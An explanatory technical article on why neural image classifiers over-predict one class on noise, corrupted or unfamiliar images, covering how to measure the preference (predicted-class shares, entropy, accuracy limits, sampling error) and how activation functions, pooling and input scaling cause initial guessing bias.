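# Which class an image classifier over-predicts when it cannot generalise

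## Why a classifier can have a preferred class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights, are set by training on pictures that people have labelled. The network usually labels new pictures of the same sort correctly, but it also has to label every other sort of picture, because the list has no entry for "none of these". Those labels often pile up on one or a few classes. A preferred class is one that a model predicts more often than the true labels warrant, on inputs that it cannot classify properly. For inputs with no true label, such as random noise, the comparison is with an even split across the classes. "Preferred class" is not a standard term. Some researchers write of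 "prediction bias" or a bias towards certain categories, and several report the pattern only in passing.

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, trained a ResNet18, a widely used network design, on only the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 92.7% of its validation images correctly, but it labelled every random-noise image a cat, even though the noise looks no more like a cat than a dog to a person. Dai had expected images from outside the two classes to fall into them more or less at random.

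### From an image to an answer

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In Dai's ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the early layers responded mostly to colours and textures, and the late layers to objects and parts of objects. The last hidden layer produces a vector of activations, called the features, which is typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. The final step uses only these features, so two pictures with the same features get the same answer, however different they look.

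The final step gives every class a raw score, its logit. The formula, which the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) sets out in its standard form, is linear:

logit of class c = (weights of c) · features + bias of c

The dot means multiplying each feature by the weight that class c has for it, then adding up the products. This term contains whatever the network has extracted from the picture. A feature with a large positive weight counts as evidence for the class, and one with a negative weight counts against it. The bias term is a single number per class, which training sets and which is then the same for every picture. "Bias" is a technical word here, and a large bias term is not itself a preferred class, though it could produce one. If the features were all zero, the logits would equal the bias terms, and the class with the largest bias term would win every time. But when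 Dai checked a ten-class network, the class that won on noise did not have the largest bias term, so this natural first guess did not explain the result.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) ÷ (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The exponential in softmax makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The classifier then reports the class with the highest logit, its argmax prediction. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that because softmax keeps the logits in order, we can find the argmax prediction from the logits without computing probabilities.

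The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The lecture notes *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) stress that only the true class's probability enters the loss. The other classes' probabilities affect it indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to one. Training adjusts the weights and bias terms of all layers to lower the average loss over the training images. A network that ignored its input would minimise this average by always returning the label proportions of the training data (the "optimal constant solution").

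The training loss is averaged over the training pictures, which include no static or fog unless someone adds them. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain how the network classifies such inputs. Its behaviour on them is a by-product of what it learned from other pictures, and perhaps of its random initial weights.

### Why some class always wins

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to choose from that list even when no class fits. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) illustrates this with the famous photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston, shown to Inception-v4, a network with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. None of those classes fits the picture. The network labelled it "volleyball" with a probability of 0.38, and its top five classes were all related to sport, which is about as sensible as an answer from that list can be. The paper's alternative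 method can return an empty set of labels, and it did so for all 100 random-noise images in the test.

How little it takes to win becomes clear from the difference between two logits. For the cat-dog network,

lead of cat over dog = (weights of cat − weights of dog) · features + (bias of cat − bias of dog)

A two-class classifier predicts "cat" whenever the cat logit is above the other logit, however small the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives the cat class a softmax probability of 52.5% and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%, but the argmax prediction is the same. With ten classes, a class whose logit is 0.1 above nine equal logits is still the prediction, with a softmax probability of just 10.9%.

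Suppose that a thousand images of static all produce nearly the same features. They then all produce nearly the same lead, so if that lead is slightly positive for one image, it will be slightly positive for almost all of them. The network will answer "cat" for almost every image without strong evidence for a cat in any of them. The strength of this preference depends on the size of the average lead relative to how much the lead varies between images. A small lead that rarely changes sign is enough for a very strong preference, while a large average lead can still produce mixed answers if the features vary a lot.

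There is some evidence that noise behaves like this. Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*, used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. All 1,000 of their noise images were assigned to three of the ten classes, while 1,000 photographs of objects foreign to CIFAR-10 were spread more evenly. When Lee and Lee plotted the features on a two-dimensional map, the noise images formed one cluster, separate from those of the real classes, while the foreign objects were scattered across several classes. They attribute the narrow range of predictions to this clustering. These results call for some caution because maps of this kind distort distances and the comparison included models that had seen noise images in training, but the same cluster appeared in a model that had not.

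### The kinds of input on which a model fails

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. The term covers several quite different situations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Pure noise is the extreme case. It contains no object, no answer is correct, and one noise image is statistically much like the next.

A corrupted image still has a true label, but the label is harder to recover. The standard test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to ImageNet photographs (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026). The clearest recent numbers on preferred classes come from this kind of input. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) counted how often an ImageNet network predicted each class on photographs under heavy artificial fog. It labelled 25.5% of them "geyser",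 against a true share of 0.2%. Under medium-strength Gaussian noise, the network showed no comparable preference, and the median class received the expected 0.1% of predictions. The preference evidently depends heavily on the type and strength of the corruption.

The shift need not be visible to a layperson. Nielen and colleagues also trained a network on tissue slides from one hospital and ran it on slides from another, where staining and scanners differ. It labelled 85.0% of the new image patches "normal", although only 49.6% were. Since it labelled only 15.0% "tumour" and 50.4% showed a tumour, it must have missed at least seven in ten tumour patches. On slides from a third hospital the over-prediction was much milder, with 62.8% labelled "normal" against a true 49.8%. They explain that a change in the images moves the features while the last layer's weights and bias terms stay fixed after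 training, so images of one class move into another class's region. This fits the last-layer formula well.

Another group consists of known objects in a new style, such as a drawing or sculpture of a dog shown to a network that learned dogs from photographs. ImageNet-R collects such renditions, and ObjectNet collects photographs of objects taken under controlled conditions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* uses both to test how well a model's errors can be told apart from its correct answers. That test does not require counting how many errors go to each class.

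Images of objects that the network never saw in training also have no correct label among its classes, but unlike noise, they contain shapes, textures and backgrounds that may resemble those of a listed class. Dai's cat-dog network classified 72.5% of horses as dogs and most ships, planes and frogs as cats. But when *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and on microscopy images, the predictions were scattered over many unrelated labels. Unfamiliar images therefore do not always produce a preferred class, even when a person would say they all show the same thing.

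Finally, there are ordinary test images that the network has not learned to separate. They come from the same source as the training data, so they are not OOD. A model that cannot tell two similar classes apart may assign most of the doubtful images to one of the two, and so predict that class more often than it occurs.

### Confident, wrong, and wrong in the same direction

Giving a wrong answer with high confidence and favouring one class are different properties of a network, and people measure them differently. They often occur together and are easy to confuse.

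Confidence is usually the softmax probability of the predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that it can be high even when the prediction is wrong or the input is unlike the training data. A classifier for handwritten digits gave its predicted class a mean probability of 91% on Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 77% on noise, 72% on photographs of scenes, and 80% on the CIFAR-10 test images it misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed these high values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. Still, confidence was lower on average for misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs than for correctly classified ones. A random CIFAR-10 test image has a higher top probability than a random noise image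 about 97% of the time.

The tables in Hendrycks and Gimpel don't show whether a classifier has a preferred class, because they report how high the top probability was but not which class it belonged to. A digit classifier could assign 91% probability to "8" for every noise image, or to a different digit each time, and the average would be the same.

Nor does an error rate settle it. A single mistake, such as the boxing match that came out as volleyball, has no direction. A preference shows up only in the answers to a whole collection of inputs, a probe set, as the share of it that each class receives. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, looked at accuracy and at the spread of answers side by side. They showed degraded photographs to people and to three ImageNet networks, with equal numbers of images from 16 everyday categories.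 As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed more or less evenly spread. The networks' answers narrowed. Under strong uniform noise ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost regardless of what was in the picture. With phase noise, which scrambles how an image's component waves line up, it answered "dog" or "bird". (A network that always answers "bottle" on such a set is right one time in sixteen, so a preferred class even collects some correct answers.)

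In the same work, Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks directly on distorted images. Some of these networks remained inaccurate on unfamiliar types of noise, but they spread their answers almost evenly over the 16 categories rather than favouring one class.

The three networks without such training, however, became more certain again under the heaviest uniform noise, while their answers narrowed to a few classes. The argmax rule might create this preference by hiding the network's uncertainty, so Geirhos and colleagues tried replacing it. They had a ResNet-50 draw its answer at random according to its softmax probabilities, after flattening these until the answers were as evenly spread as people's. At a moderate noise level, its accuracy fell below 10%, while people scored 75%. Argmax can exaggerate a small lead, but randomising the answer did not recover information that the network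 had failed to extract.

Inferring a preference from average probabilities takes a little more care. *Panda* (2025) reports that for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the predicted class distribution moves further from the true one when CIFAR-10 images are corrupted. This predicted distribution is the average of the softmax outputs over all test images. A class's average can rise because the model gives it more probability in many images where it still ranks second, even if the model doesn't predict that class more often.

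### What might pick the class

None of this explains why the over-predicted class should be "cat", "bottle" or "geyser" in particular. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true of the same network on different inputs. The network's design and the scale of its inputs may favour a class before training begins. The network may over-predict the most common label in its training data. When an input leaves little signal in the network, the bias terms and other constants may determine the prediction, and when the signal is very strong, the network may predict the class whose logit rises fastest. It may also predict a class because that class's training pictures resemble the input, as Nielen and colleagues suspect of fog and geysers.

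## How the preference is measured

To test any of these explanations, a researcher first gives a trained model a probe set and records the argmax prediction for each image. The number of predictions for a class divided by the number of images is that class's predicted-class share. If a model predicts "cat" for 600 of 1,000 images, the share of cat is 0.6, regardless of what the images contain or how confident the predictions are. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2024) and *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) both use G with a subscript for the class to denote this share. Both works are mainly about untrained networks, but the definition is the same after training.

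### Choosing images and counting answers

Predictions need to be counted separately for each kind of input. Dai also trained a network of the same design as the cat-dog network on the planes and dogs of CIFAR-10. This network classified 99.7% of noise images, 95.1% of ships and 88.8% of cars as planes, but 85.6% of horses as dogs. If Dai had pooled these images, the share classified as planes would have depended partly on how many of them were horses.

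The probe sets should include ordinary validation photographs, with equal numbers from each class. If a model over-predicts cats on these, its preference is general and not limited to images on which it fails. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) included such a baseline. On undistorted photographs, in colour or greyscale, its three ImageNet networks spread their answers almost evenly over 16 everyday categories. The answers became concentrated in fewer categories only when the researchers lowered the contrast, added noise or otherwise distorted the pictures.

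How the images are prepared also affects the measured preference. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) gave their noise the same mean and variance as the photographs in the dataset, so it was not unusually bright or high in contrast. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) used 32×32-pixel noise to save computing time, although the ImageNet networks it tested were trained on 224×224-pixel images. Any preference in that experiment could therefore come from the image size as well as the noise.

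When the images have labels, the next step is to subtract each class's true share from its predicted share, which gives the excess share. For the foggy photographs of Nielen and colleagues, "geyser" had an excess share of 25.3 percentage points (25.5% minus 0.2%). For their tissue slides from the second hospital, "normal" had an excess share of 35.4 points (85.0% minus 49.6%). The tissue network had the stronger preference by this measure, but the fog network predicted "geyser" more than 100 times as often as it occurred, while the tissue network predicted "normal" only 1.7 times as often. It makes sense to report both the difference and the ratio, because the difference gives the minimum share of answers that must be wrong and the ratio shows more clearly that a rare class has become a common answer.

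### A constructed example

Suppose a researcher tests a five-class model on 1,000 clean photographs, the same photographs with artificial fog, and 1,000 noise images, and gets the following predictions.

| Class | Photographs of this class | Predictions, clean | Predictions, foggy | Predictions, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 200 | 210 | 460 | 30 |
| Cat | 200 | 225 | 150 | 940 |
| Dog | 200 | 185 | 120 | 20 |
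| Frog | 200 | 195 | 190 | 10 |
| Ship | 200 | 185 | 80 | 0 |

In the fog, "bird" has a share of 46% against a true share of 20%, so its excess share is 26 points. The other four classes fall short of their true shares by 5, 8, 1 and 12 points, which also total 26 because the shares sum to one. On the clean photographs, the excess of "bird" is 1 point, so the fog added 25, and no class is more than 2.5 points above its true share. On the noise images, "cat" exceeds the even split of 20% by 74 points, so this model prefers a different class on each of the two difficult probe sets.

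These counts don't show whether the model mistook mostly ships for birds or a few images from every other class. A confusion matrix, a table that breaks down the predictions by the true class of the image, shows this. A class that gains predictions from all the others behaves like a default answer, but one that gains them from a single similar class may only reflect an ordinary mix-up.

### One number for a whole probe set

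The simplest summary is the largest share: 0.225 on the clean photographs, 0.46 in the fog and 0.94 on the noise. It ignores how the remaining predictions are distributed. Entropy takes all the shares into account:

entropy = − sum over classes of (share × log₂ share)

A class that the model never predicts contributes zero to the entropy. The entropy is 0 bits if every prediction goes to one class, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ K if all K classes have equal shares. For five classes, the maximum is 2.322 bits. In the example, the entropy of the model's predictions is 2.318 bits on clean photographs, 2.04 in the fog and 0.41 on noise. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common classes that would produce the same entropy, which is about 4.1 for the fog and 1.3 for the noise.

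Geirhos and colleagues used this measure in their 2017 experiments, where 16 categories gave a maximum of 4 bits. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two older ImageNet networks, the entropy was close to zero under the heaviest noise. At a somewhat lower noise level, AlexNet classified 92.32% of images as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 85.71%, while VGG-16 classified 62.50% as "dog". Entropy doesn't show which class a network over-predicts, because it is zero for any network that always predicts the same class. A study of that question therefore has to report each class's share of the predictions.

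A cruder measure is the number of classes the classifier never predicts. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes received no predictions across a million noise samples. This count shows that predictions are uneven, but not whether they went to one class or to several hundred.

### The limit on accuracy

If the labelled images are balanced, the largest share puts a ceiling on accuracy. Let there be N images, divided equally among K classes, and let the most frequently predicted class have a share s. The model gives this answer sN times, but only N/K images belong to the class. At least sN − N/K answers must therefore be wrong. Dividing by N and subtracting the result from one gives the limit that Francazi and colleagues state:

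accuracy ≤ 1 − (s − 1/K)

If a model gives its preferred class 0.6 of its predictions and there are ten equally common classes, its accuracy can be at most 1 − (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5. In a set of 1,000 images, the model predicts the preferred class 600 times, but only 100 images belong to it, so at least 500 predictions are wrong.

When the model over-predicts several classes, adding their excess shares gives a tighter upper limit on accuracy. If two of ten classes each have a share of 0.3, the formula for the largest share gives a limit of 0.8. Counting the excess of both classes lowers the limit to 0.6.

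In the 2017 noise experiment, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92.32% of the time at one noise level, so by the formula its accuracy there was at most 13.9%. The limit is 20.5% for GoogLeNet and 43.8% for VGG-16. Low accuracy does not imply that a model prefers one class, because a model that guesses evenly at random among ten classes has no preference and is still right only 10% of the time.

### Average probabilities are a different measurement

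*Panda* reports the mean softmax output of each class instead of a count of predictions. These means can differ widely from each class's share of predictions, though the two look similar and both sum to one over the classes.

If a ten-class model always gives one class a logit 0.02 higher than the other nine, which are all equal, that class's softmax probability is exp(0.02) ÷ (exp(0.02) + 9), or about 0.102, on every image. Its mean softmax output is therefore also about 0.102, barely above the even split of 0.1. But the model predicts that class every time, so the class's predicted-class share is 100%.

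The error can also go the other way. Suppose a cat-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 0.49 on 60 images and 0.99 on the other 40. The mean probability of "cat" is 0.69, although the network predicts "cat" only 40% of the time.

This second kind of error is limited. A class that doesn't win has a probability of at most one half, because the winner has at least as much. If a class has a mean softmax output of m and wins on a share s of the images, then m can be at most s + (1 − s)/2, so s ≥ 2m − 1. A mean of 0.95 therefore guarantees a share of at least 0.9, but a mean below one half guarantees no minimum share. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025), an untrained ResNet-50 gave one class a mean probability close to 1 on the CIFAR-10 validation images, so that class must also have won on nearly all of them.

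A low mean can be much harder to interpret. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, "kite" had the highest mean probability on 100 noise images, at 0.0836, about 84 times an even split over 1,000 classes. Inception-v4 could have given "kite" roughly this probability on every image and predicted it every time, or it could have given "kite" a probability near 1 on eight images and near 0 on the others. The reported standard error of 0.028 suggests the second, if it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 100. The standard deviation would then be 0.28, which is about as large as it can be for numbers between 0 and 1 with this mean. If 0.028 is instead the spread between individual images, the first is more likely. A count of argmax predictions would have distinguished the two cases.

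*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) plots a CIFAR-10 network's average predictions on increasingly noisy pictures of cars. These averages move towards the label proportions of the training data, about 0.1 for each of the ten equally common classes. Such averages could come from evenly spread predictions or from a single class that always wins by a tiny margin, so they don't show whether the network favours one class. The paper's main measure, the distance between a model's outputs and the optimal constant solution, has the same limitation.

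Grouping classes can also skew the measured preference. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues converted probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet classes into one of 16 categories by adding up the probabilities within each category and choosing the highest sum. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a network that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would give dogs more than 10% in total, and "dog" could win without any breed ranking first. This might explain some of the "dog" answers to phase noise, but it is a poor explanation for "bottle", which covers far fewer ImageNet classes.

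### What OOD-detection papers report

Many papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test image classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, but they seem to publish the predicted classes only rarely. OOD detection aims to flag the unfamiliar inputs, so these papers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input receives a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical-imaging benchmarks, combines the AUROC with the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold and with measures of precision.

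*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compares 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. One test used a classifier for skin lesions, which are red, on pictures with ink marks. A method called Mahalanobis Score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. AUROC measures how well a method detects such images, but not which diagnosis the classifier gave them. Nielen and colleagues (2026) did publish class counts, which is unusual. Any such experiment already runs the images through the classifier, so adding a table of predictions would take almost no extra work.

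### How unfamiliar is a probe set?

To test whether a preference becomes stronger as images become less familiar, researchers need to rank probe sets by unfamiliarity. Kang and colleagues use an OOD score, which they compute separately from the classifier under study. They extract features from the training and probe images with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. They then train a linear classifier on these features to predict which of the two collections an image came from, using equal numbers from each. The OOD score is the average probability that this linear classifier assigns to "probe set" on probe images. A score of 0.5 means that it cannot tell the collections apart, and 1 means that it always can.

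But images can be easy to tell apart from the training set without being hard to classify. Kang and colleagues describe a probe set made up of training images that all share a feature. Suppose that snow appears in 5% of the training images and in every probe image. The correct probability that a snowy image comes from the probe set is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The OOD score is therefore close to its maximum, even though the image classifier was trained on pictures like these and may label them correctly.

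The score also cannot rank probe sets that have all reached 1. Light and heavy static may both be perfectly distinguishable from photographs, even if a network's outputs for them differ greatly. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting next to the OOD score wherever the images have labels.

Accuracy is also useful for comparing classifiers. In the 2017 experiments, moderate noise reduced the networks' accuracy far more than people's, so the networks' answers could have narrowed just because the task had become harder for them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also compared answers at noise levels that produced similar accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 17% at a noise width of 0.60 for people, 0.10 for AlexNet, 0.15 for GoogLeNet and 0.19 for VGG-16. The networks' pattern of errors still differed substantially from people's at these levels.

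### Separating the possible causes

A high share shows a preference but not its cause. To find the cause, the researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the preferred class changes with it.

The probe set is the easiest thing to change because this requires no new training. If a network classifies static as "cat" and fog as "bird", a fixed tendency towards one class cannot explain both predictions. Measuring how close the probe images lie to each class's training images can then help explain the difference.

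Finding out what determines the over-predicted class requires training more models. Training the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights ("seeds") tests how much the class depends on chance. If the class is "cat" for one seed and "frog" for the next, neither the training images nor the architecture determines it by itself. If it stays the same across seeds but changes with the architecture, the architecture probably matters. If it stays the same across seeds and architectures but changes with the training data, the data are the likely source. These causes can interact, so it is best to test every combination. Three architectures, two datasets and five seeds make 30 models, each of which can be tested on all the probe sets.

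The number of seeds needed depends partly on the number of classes. If each seed made the network favour one of ten classes at random, five seeds would all agree in only one of 10,000 experiments. With two classes, they would agree in one of 16. A two-class network, such as Dai's cat-dog model, therefore needs more seeds before their agreement is strong evidence of a preference.

Averaging the shares over seeds can make a preference disappear. Francazi and colleagues passed cat and dog pictures through many untrained copies of two small networks, each copy with new random weights. Copies of one design usually assigned about half of the pictures to each class. In the other design, most copies assigned either nearly all or nearly none of them to "dog". The average share of "dog" would be about 50% for both, because the second design favoured each class equally often. The shares have to be reported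 for each copy, or at least the largest share in each copy before averaging. (The same work also has a ratio for the strength of this initial bias, which compares the differences between the classes' average outputs with the variation between images.)

### Images, models and sampling error

With n independent images, the standard error of a share s is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For 940 "cat" answers to 1,000 noise images, this is 0.75 percentage points, so another thousand noise images would probably have produced a share between 92.5% and 95.5%.

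The largest share is less reliable in a small probe set, because some class will come out ahead by chance. If 100 predictions fall at random into ten classes, the most frequent class typically gets about 15 of them instead of 10. Classes can also be empty by chance. A thousand random predictions over a thousand classes would leave about 37% of the classes empty, but with the million samples used in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, practically none would be.

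This standard error describes only how the result would vary if the same model received different images. How it would vary between newly trained models is usually the more interesting question. A claim about networks in general needs many networks, so the unit of replication is the trained model, not the image. In the 2017 experiments, the error bars for each network's accuracy came from seven runs of the same trained network on different photographs. Kang and colleagues trained each model five times and reported the spread between training runs.

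The difference can be very large. Menn and colleagues gave 100 noise images to each of four CIFAR-10 networks. DenseNet40 answered "cat" for all of them, PyramidNet110 for 95 and DiaResNet164 for 77, while ResNet56 answered "bird" every time. Together, that makes 272 "cat" answers out of 400, or 68%. If we treat these as 400 independent observations, the standard error is 2.3 points. If we treat each network as one observation, it is 23 points. Even the larger figure is only rough, since four networks are very few and each had a different design. For an average over R models with n images each, the general relation is:

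squared standard error ≈ (variance between models) ÷ R + (average variance within a model) ÷ (R × n)

Using more images reduces only the second term. With a million noise images per network, the standard error in this example would still have been about 23 points.

Even models trained for the same task can respond differently to the same unfamiliar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used 50 trained instances of a radar image classifier and examined four of them closely. The share of the same 1,345 images classed as outliers was 48.3% using one instance's features and 92.0% using another's. Two of the four differed by 24 percentage points on this set but by only 2 on another. These figures measure how unusual the images were relative to each model's features, not which class it predicted, so they are only indirect evidence that predicted-class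 shares vary as much.

The evidence on which class CIFAR-10 networks over-predict is mixed. Dai's ten-class network assigned nearly all noise images to "bird", even after Dai retrained it from different random weights, and so did networks with other architectures, such as VGG-16. Dai concluded that the preference probably came from the dataset, but did not say how many networks were involved. Menn and colleagues tested four networks that had learned the same ten classes. One always chose "bird", but the other three mostly chose "cat". Training each of these designs several times would show whether the choice between "cat" and "bird" depends on the architecture or on the random starting weights.

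## Bias present before training: network design and input scaling

A neural network can favour one class even before training, when its weights are still random. Francazi and colleagues showed that many common designs assign most images to one class at this stage, a tendency they named initial guessing bias (IGB). They also worked out which choices of design and input scaling produce it. If some of this bias survived training, it might help explain why the CIFAR-10 networks of Menn and colleagues gave different answers to noise.

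### Fixed weights, many images

Theorists usually study random networks by taking one image and averaging over many draws of the weights. This hides any one network's bias, because each class is favoured equally often across the draws. Francazi and colleagues instead draw the weights once and pass the whole dataset through that one network.

The logit of "cat" varies from image to image around an average value, its centre, and the logit of "dog" varies around a different centre. Both centres depend on the network's random weights, so a copy with different random weights has different centres. For networks with very wide layers and images made of random numbers, Francazi and colleagues prove that each logit follows a normal distribution across the images, with the same spread for every class, and that the centres are themselves drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

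If the two centres are far apart compared with the spread, the class with the higher centre wins on nearly every image. If they almost coincide, each class wins on about half. A single ratio captures this:

γ = (variance of a class's centre over draws of the weights) ÷ (variance of its logit over the images)

### From γ to a class's share

For two classes, γ alone determines how the predicted-class share varies between networks. Let M be the variance in γ's numerator and V the variance in its denominator. In a network with fixed weights, cat's lead over dog varies across images with mean D, the difference between the two centres. Its variance is 2V, because the variances of two independent quantities add when one is subtracted from the other. The share of images with a positive lead is therefore Φ(D ÷ √(2V)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

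The distance D also varies, but between networks and not between images. It has mean zero and variance 2M, so we can write it as √(2M) · z, where z is a standard normal variable. The factors of 2 cancel:

share of cat = Φ(√(2M) · z ÷ √(2V)) = Φ(√γ · z)

Each network gets one value of z when its weights are drawn. The sign of z determines which class the network favours, and γ and the size of z determine how strongly.

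| γ | Share of the favoured class in the median network | Networks in which one class gets over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% |

When γ is 1, the formula becomes Φ(z). Because Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal variable z, every share from 0% to 100% is then equally likely. When γ is below 1, the shares of different networks cluster around 50%, and when it is above 1, they cluster near 0% and 100%.

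Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, call a network "neutral" if γ is below 1 and "prejudiced" if it is above. Yet with γ at 0.9, which counts as neutral, the favoured class still gets 74% of the images in the median network. Francazi and colleagues are stricter and say bias is absent only when γ falls to zero as the number of images grows.

### The value for one ReLU layer

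Consider a network with no bias terms and one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its input pixels are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

Each hidden unit first forms a weighted sum of the pixels. With the usual random weights, this sum varies over the images like a normal variable with mean 0 and some variance s². ReLU then sets the negative half to zero. The mean of the result is

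m = s ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399 s

The mean of its square is s²/2, because only half of the original values contribute to it. Subtracting m² gives the variance:

v = s²/2 − s²/(2π) = s²(π − 1) ÷ (2π) ≈ 0.341 s²

The logit of a class is the sum of the N hidden activations, each multiplied by the weight that the class has for it. All units have the same mean m, so the centre of the class is m times the sum of its weights. Standard initialisation gives every weight a variance of s²/N, so the sum of N weights has variance s², and the centre has variance m²s². Across the images, the logit has variance v times the sum of the squared weights, which is very close to s² in a wide layer. Dividing one by the other gives

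γ = m²s² ÷ (vs²) = m² ÷ v = 1 ÷ (π − 1) ≈ 0.467

The appendix to Francazi and colleagues' paper lists the two variances as s⁴/(2π) and s⁴(π − 1)/(2π), which have the same ratio. With s² = 2, the usual setting for ReLU networks, the variances are 0.64 and 1.36. According to the formula for the share, the median network of this kind assigns 68% of the images to its favoured class, and about 6% of networks assign more than 90% to it.

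Widening the layer doesn't bring the centres of the classes closer together, because the sum of the weights has variance s² whether there are a hundred units or a million. The squared weights do average out in a layer with thousands of units, so the spread of the logits is nearly the same in every copy.

Image contrast doesn't affect the bias in this network either. Doubling all pixel values doubles both the centres and the spread, so γ stays at 0.467. Francazi and colleagues also consider a dataset in which one class of images has more contrast than the other. Each network favours the same output class for both kinds of image, and equally strongly.

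### What creates the bias and what only strengthens it

In the one-layer formula, the bias disappears if m is zero. Francazi and colleagues prove more generally that, in a network with one wide hidden layer and no bias terms, initial guessing bias arises if and only if the hidden activations (after pooling, if it is used) have a non-zero mean over the images. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. Its outputs therefore average to zero if the inputs are centred on zero, and the network spreads its answers evenly. When Francazi and colleagues subtracted the constant m from every ReLU output, the bias vanished there too.

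The result for tanh depends on the bias terms starting at zero. Bassi and colleagues extend the theory to networks whose bias terms start at random values. A bias term adds the same amount for every image, which moves the mean of a unit's activation away from zero. As a result, tanh networks can also be strongly biased.

**Max pooling** keeps only the largest activation in each small group, which raises the mean and so increases m² ÷ v. For groups of two independent ReLU units, γ is about 1.04. For groups of four, the number in a common 2×2 pooling window, it is about 2.4, five times the value without pooling. With groups of four, the median network assigns about 85% of the images to one class. Francazi and colleagues prove that γ grows without limit as the groups get larger. Max pooling can also create the bias without ReLU, because the largest of several centred values has a positive mean.

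**Uncentred inputs** have a similar effect. A network with one hidden layer and no activation function has no bias on centred inputs, but shifting every pixel value by K standard deviations makes γ equal to K². Uniform noise with values between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so K is 1.73 and γ is 3. The median network then assigns 88% of the noise images to its favoured class. Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel removes the bias, so anyone who tests an untrained network on noise should report how the pixels were scaled.

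Depth only strengthens an existing bias. In the second layer of a ReLU network, the values of different units are centred on different points. Some units are positive for nearly every image and others are almost always zero, so the layer's output depends less on the input image. The signals from different images become more alike with every layer.

Bassi and colleagues make this precise. They prove that γ is tied to the correlation c between the signals of two different images by

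c = γ ÷ (1 + γ)

After one ReLU layer, this gives a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, between images that had nothing in common. For wide ReLU layers without bias terms, a standard formula gives the correlation after the next layer:

new c = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) ÷ π

When c starts at 0, the corresponding γ is 0.47 after one hidden layer, 0.98 after two, 1.5 after three and 6.8 after ten. The median share of the favoured class at these depths is 68%, 75%, 80% and 96%. With infinitely many layers, the network would assign every image to the same class. In a tanh network with centred inputs and no bias terms, the correlation starts at zero and stays there, so adding layers does not make the network favour one class more strongly.

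### Tests on real architectures

These formulas assume very wide layers and images made of independent random numbers. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the experiments matter.

The cat and dog experiment of Francazi and colleagues compared two small designs of convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The design with tanh and average pooling split the pictures evenly, while the one with ReLU and max pooling assigned nearly all of them to one class. Because the designs differed in both activation function and pooling, this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A simulation with a single hidden layer separated them by adding ReLU and then max pooling. Without an activation function, the share of inputs assigned to one class was close to 50% in nearly every copy of the network. With ReLU, the shares varied widely between copies but were still most often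 near 50%. When max pooling was added, they were most often close to 0% or 100%.

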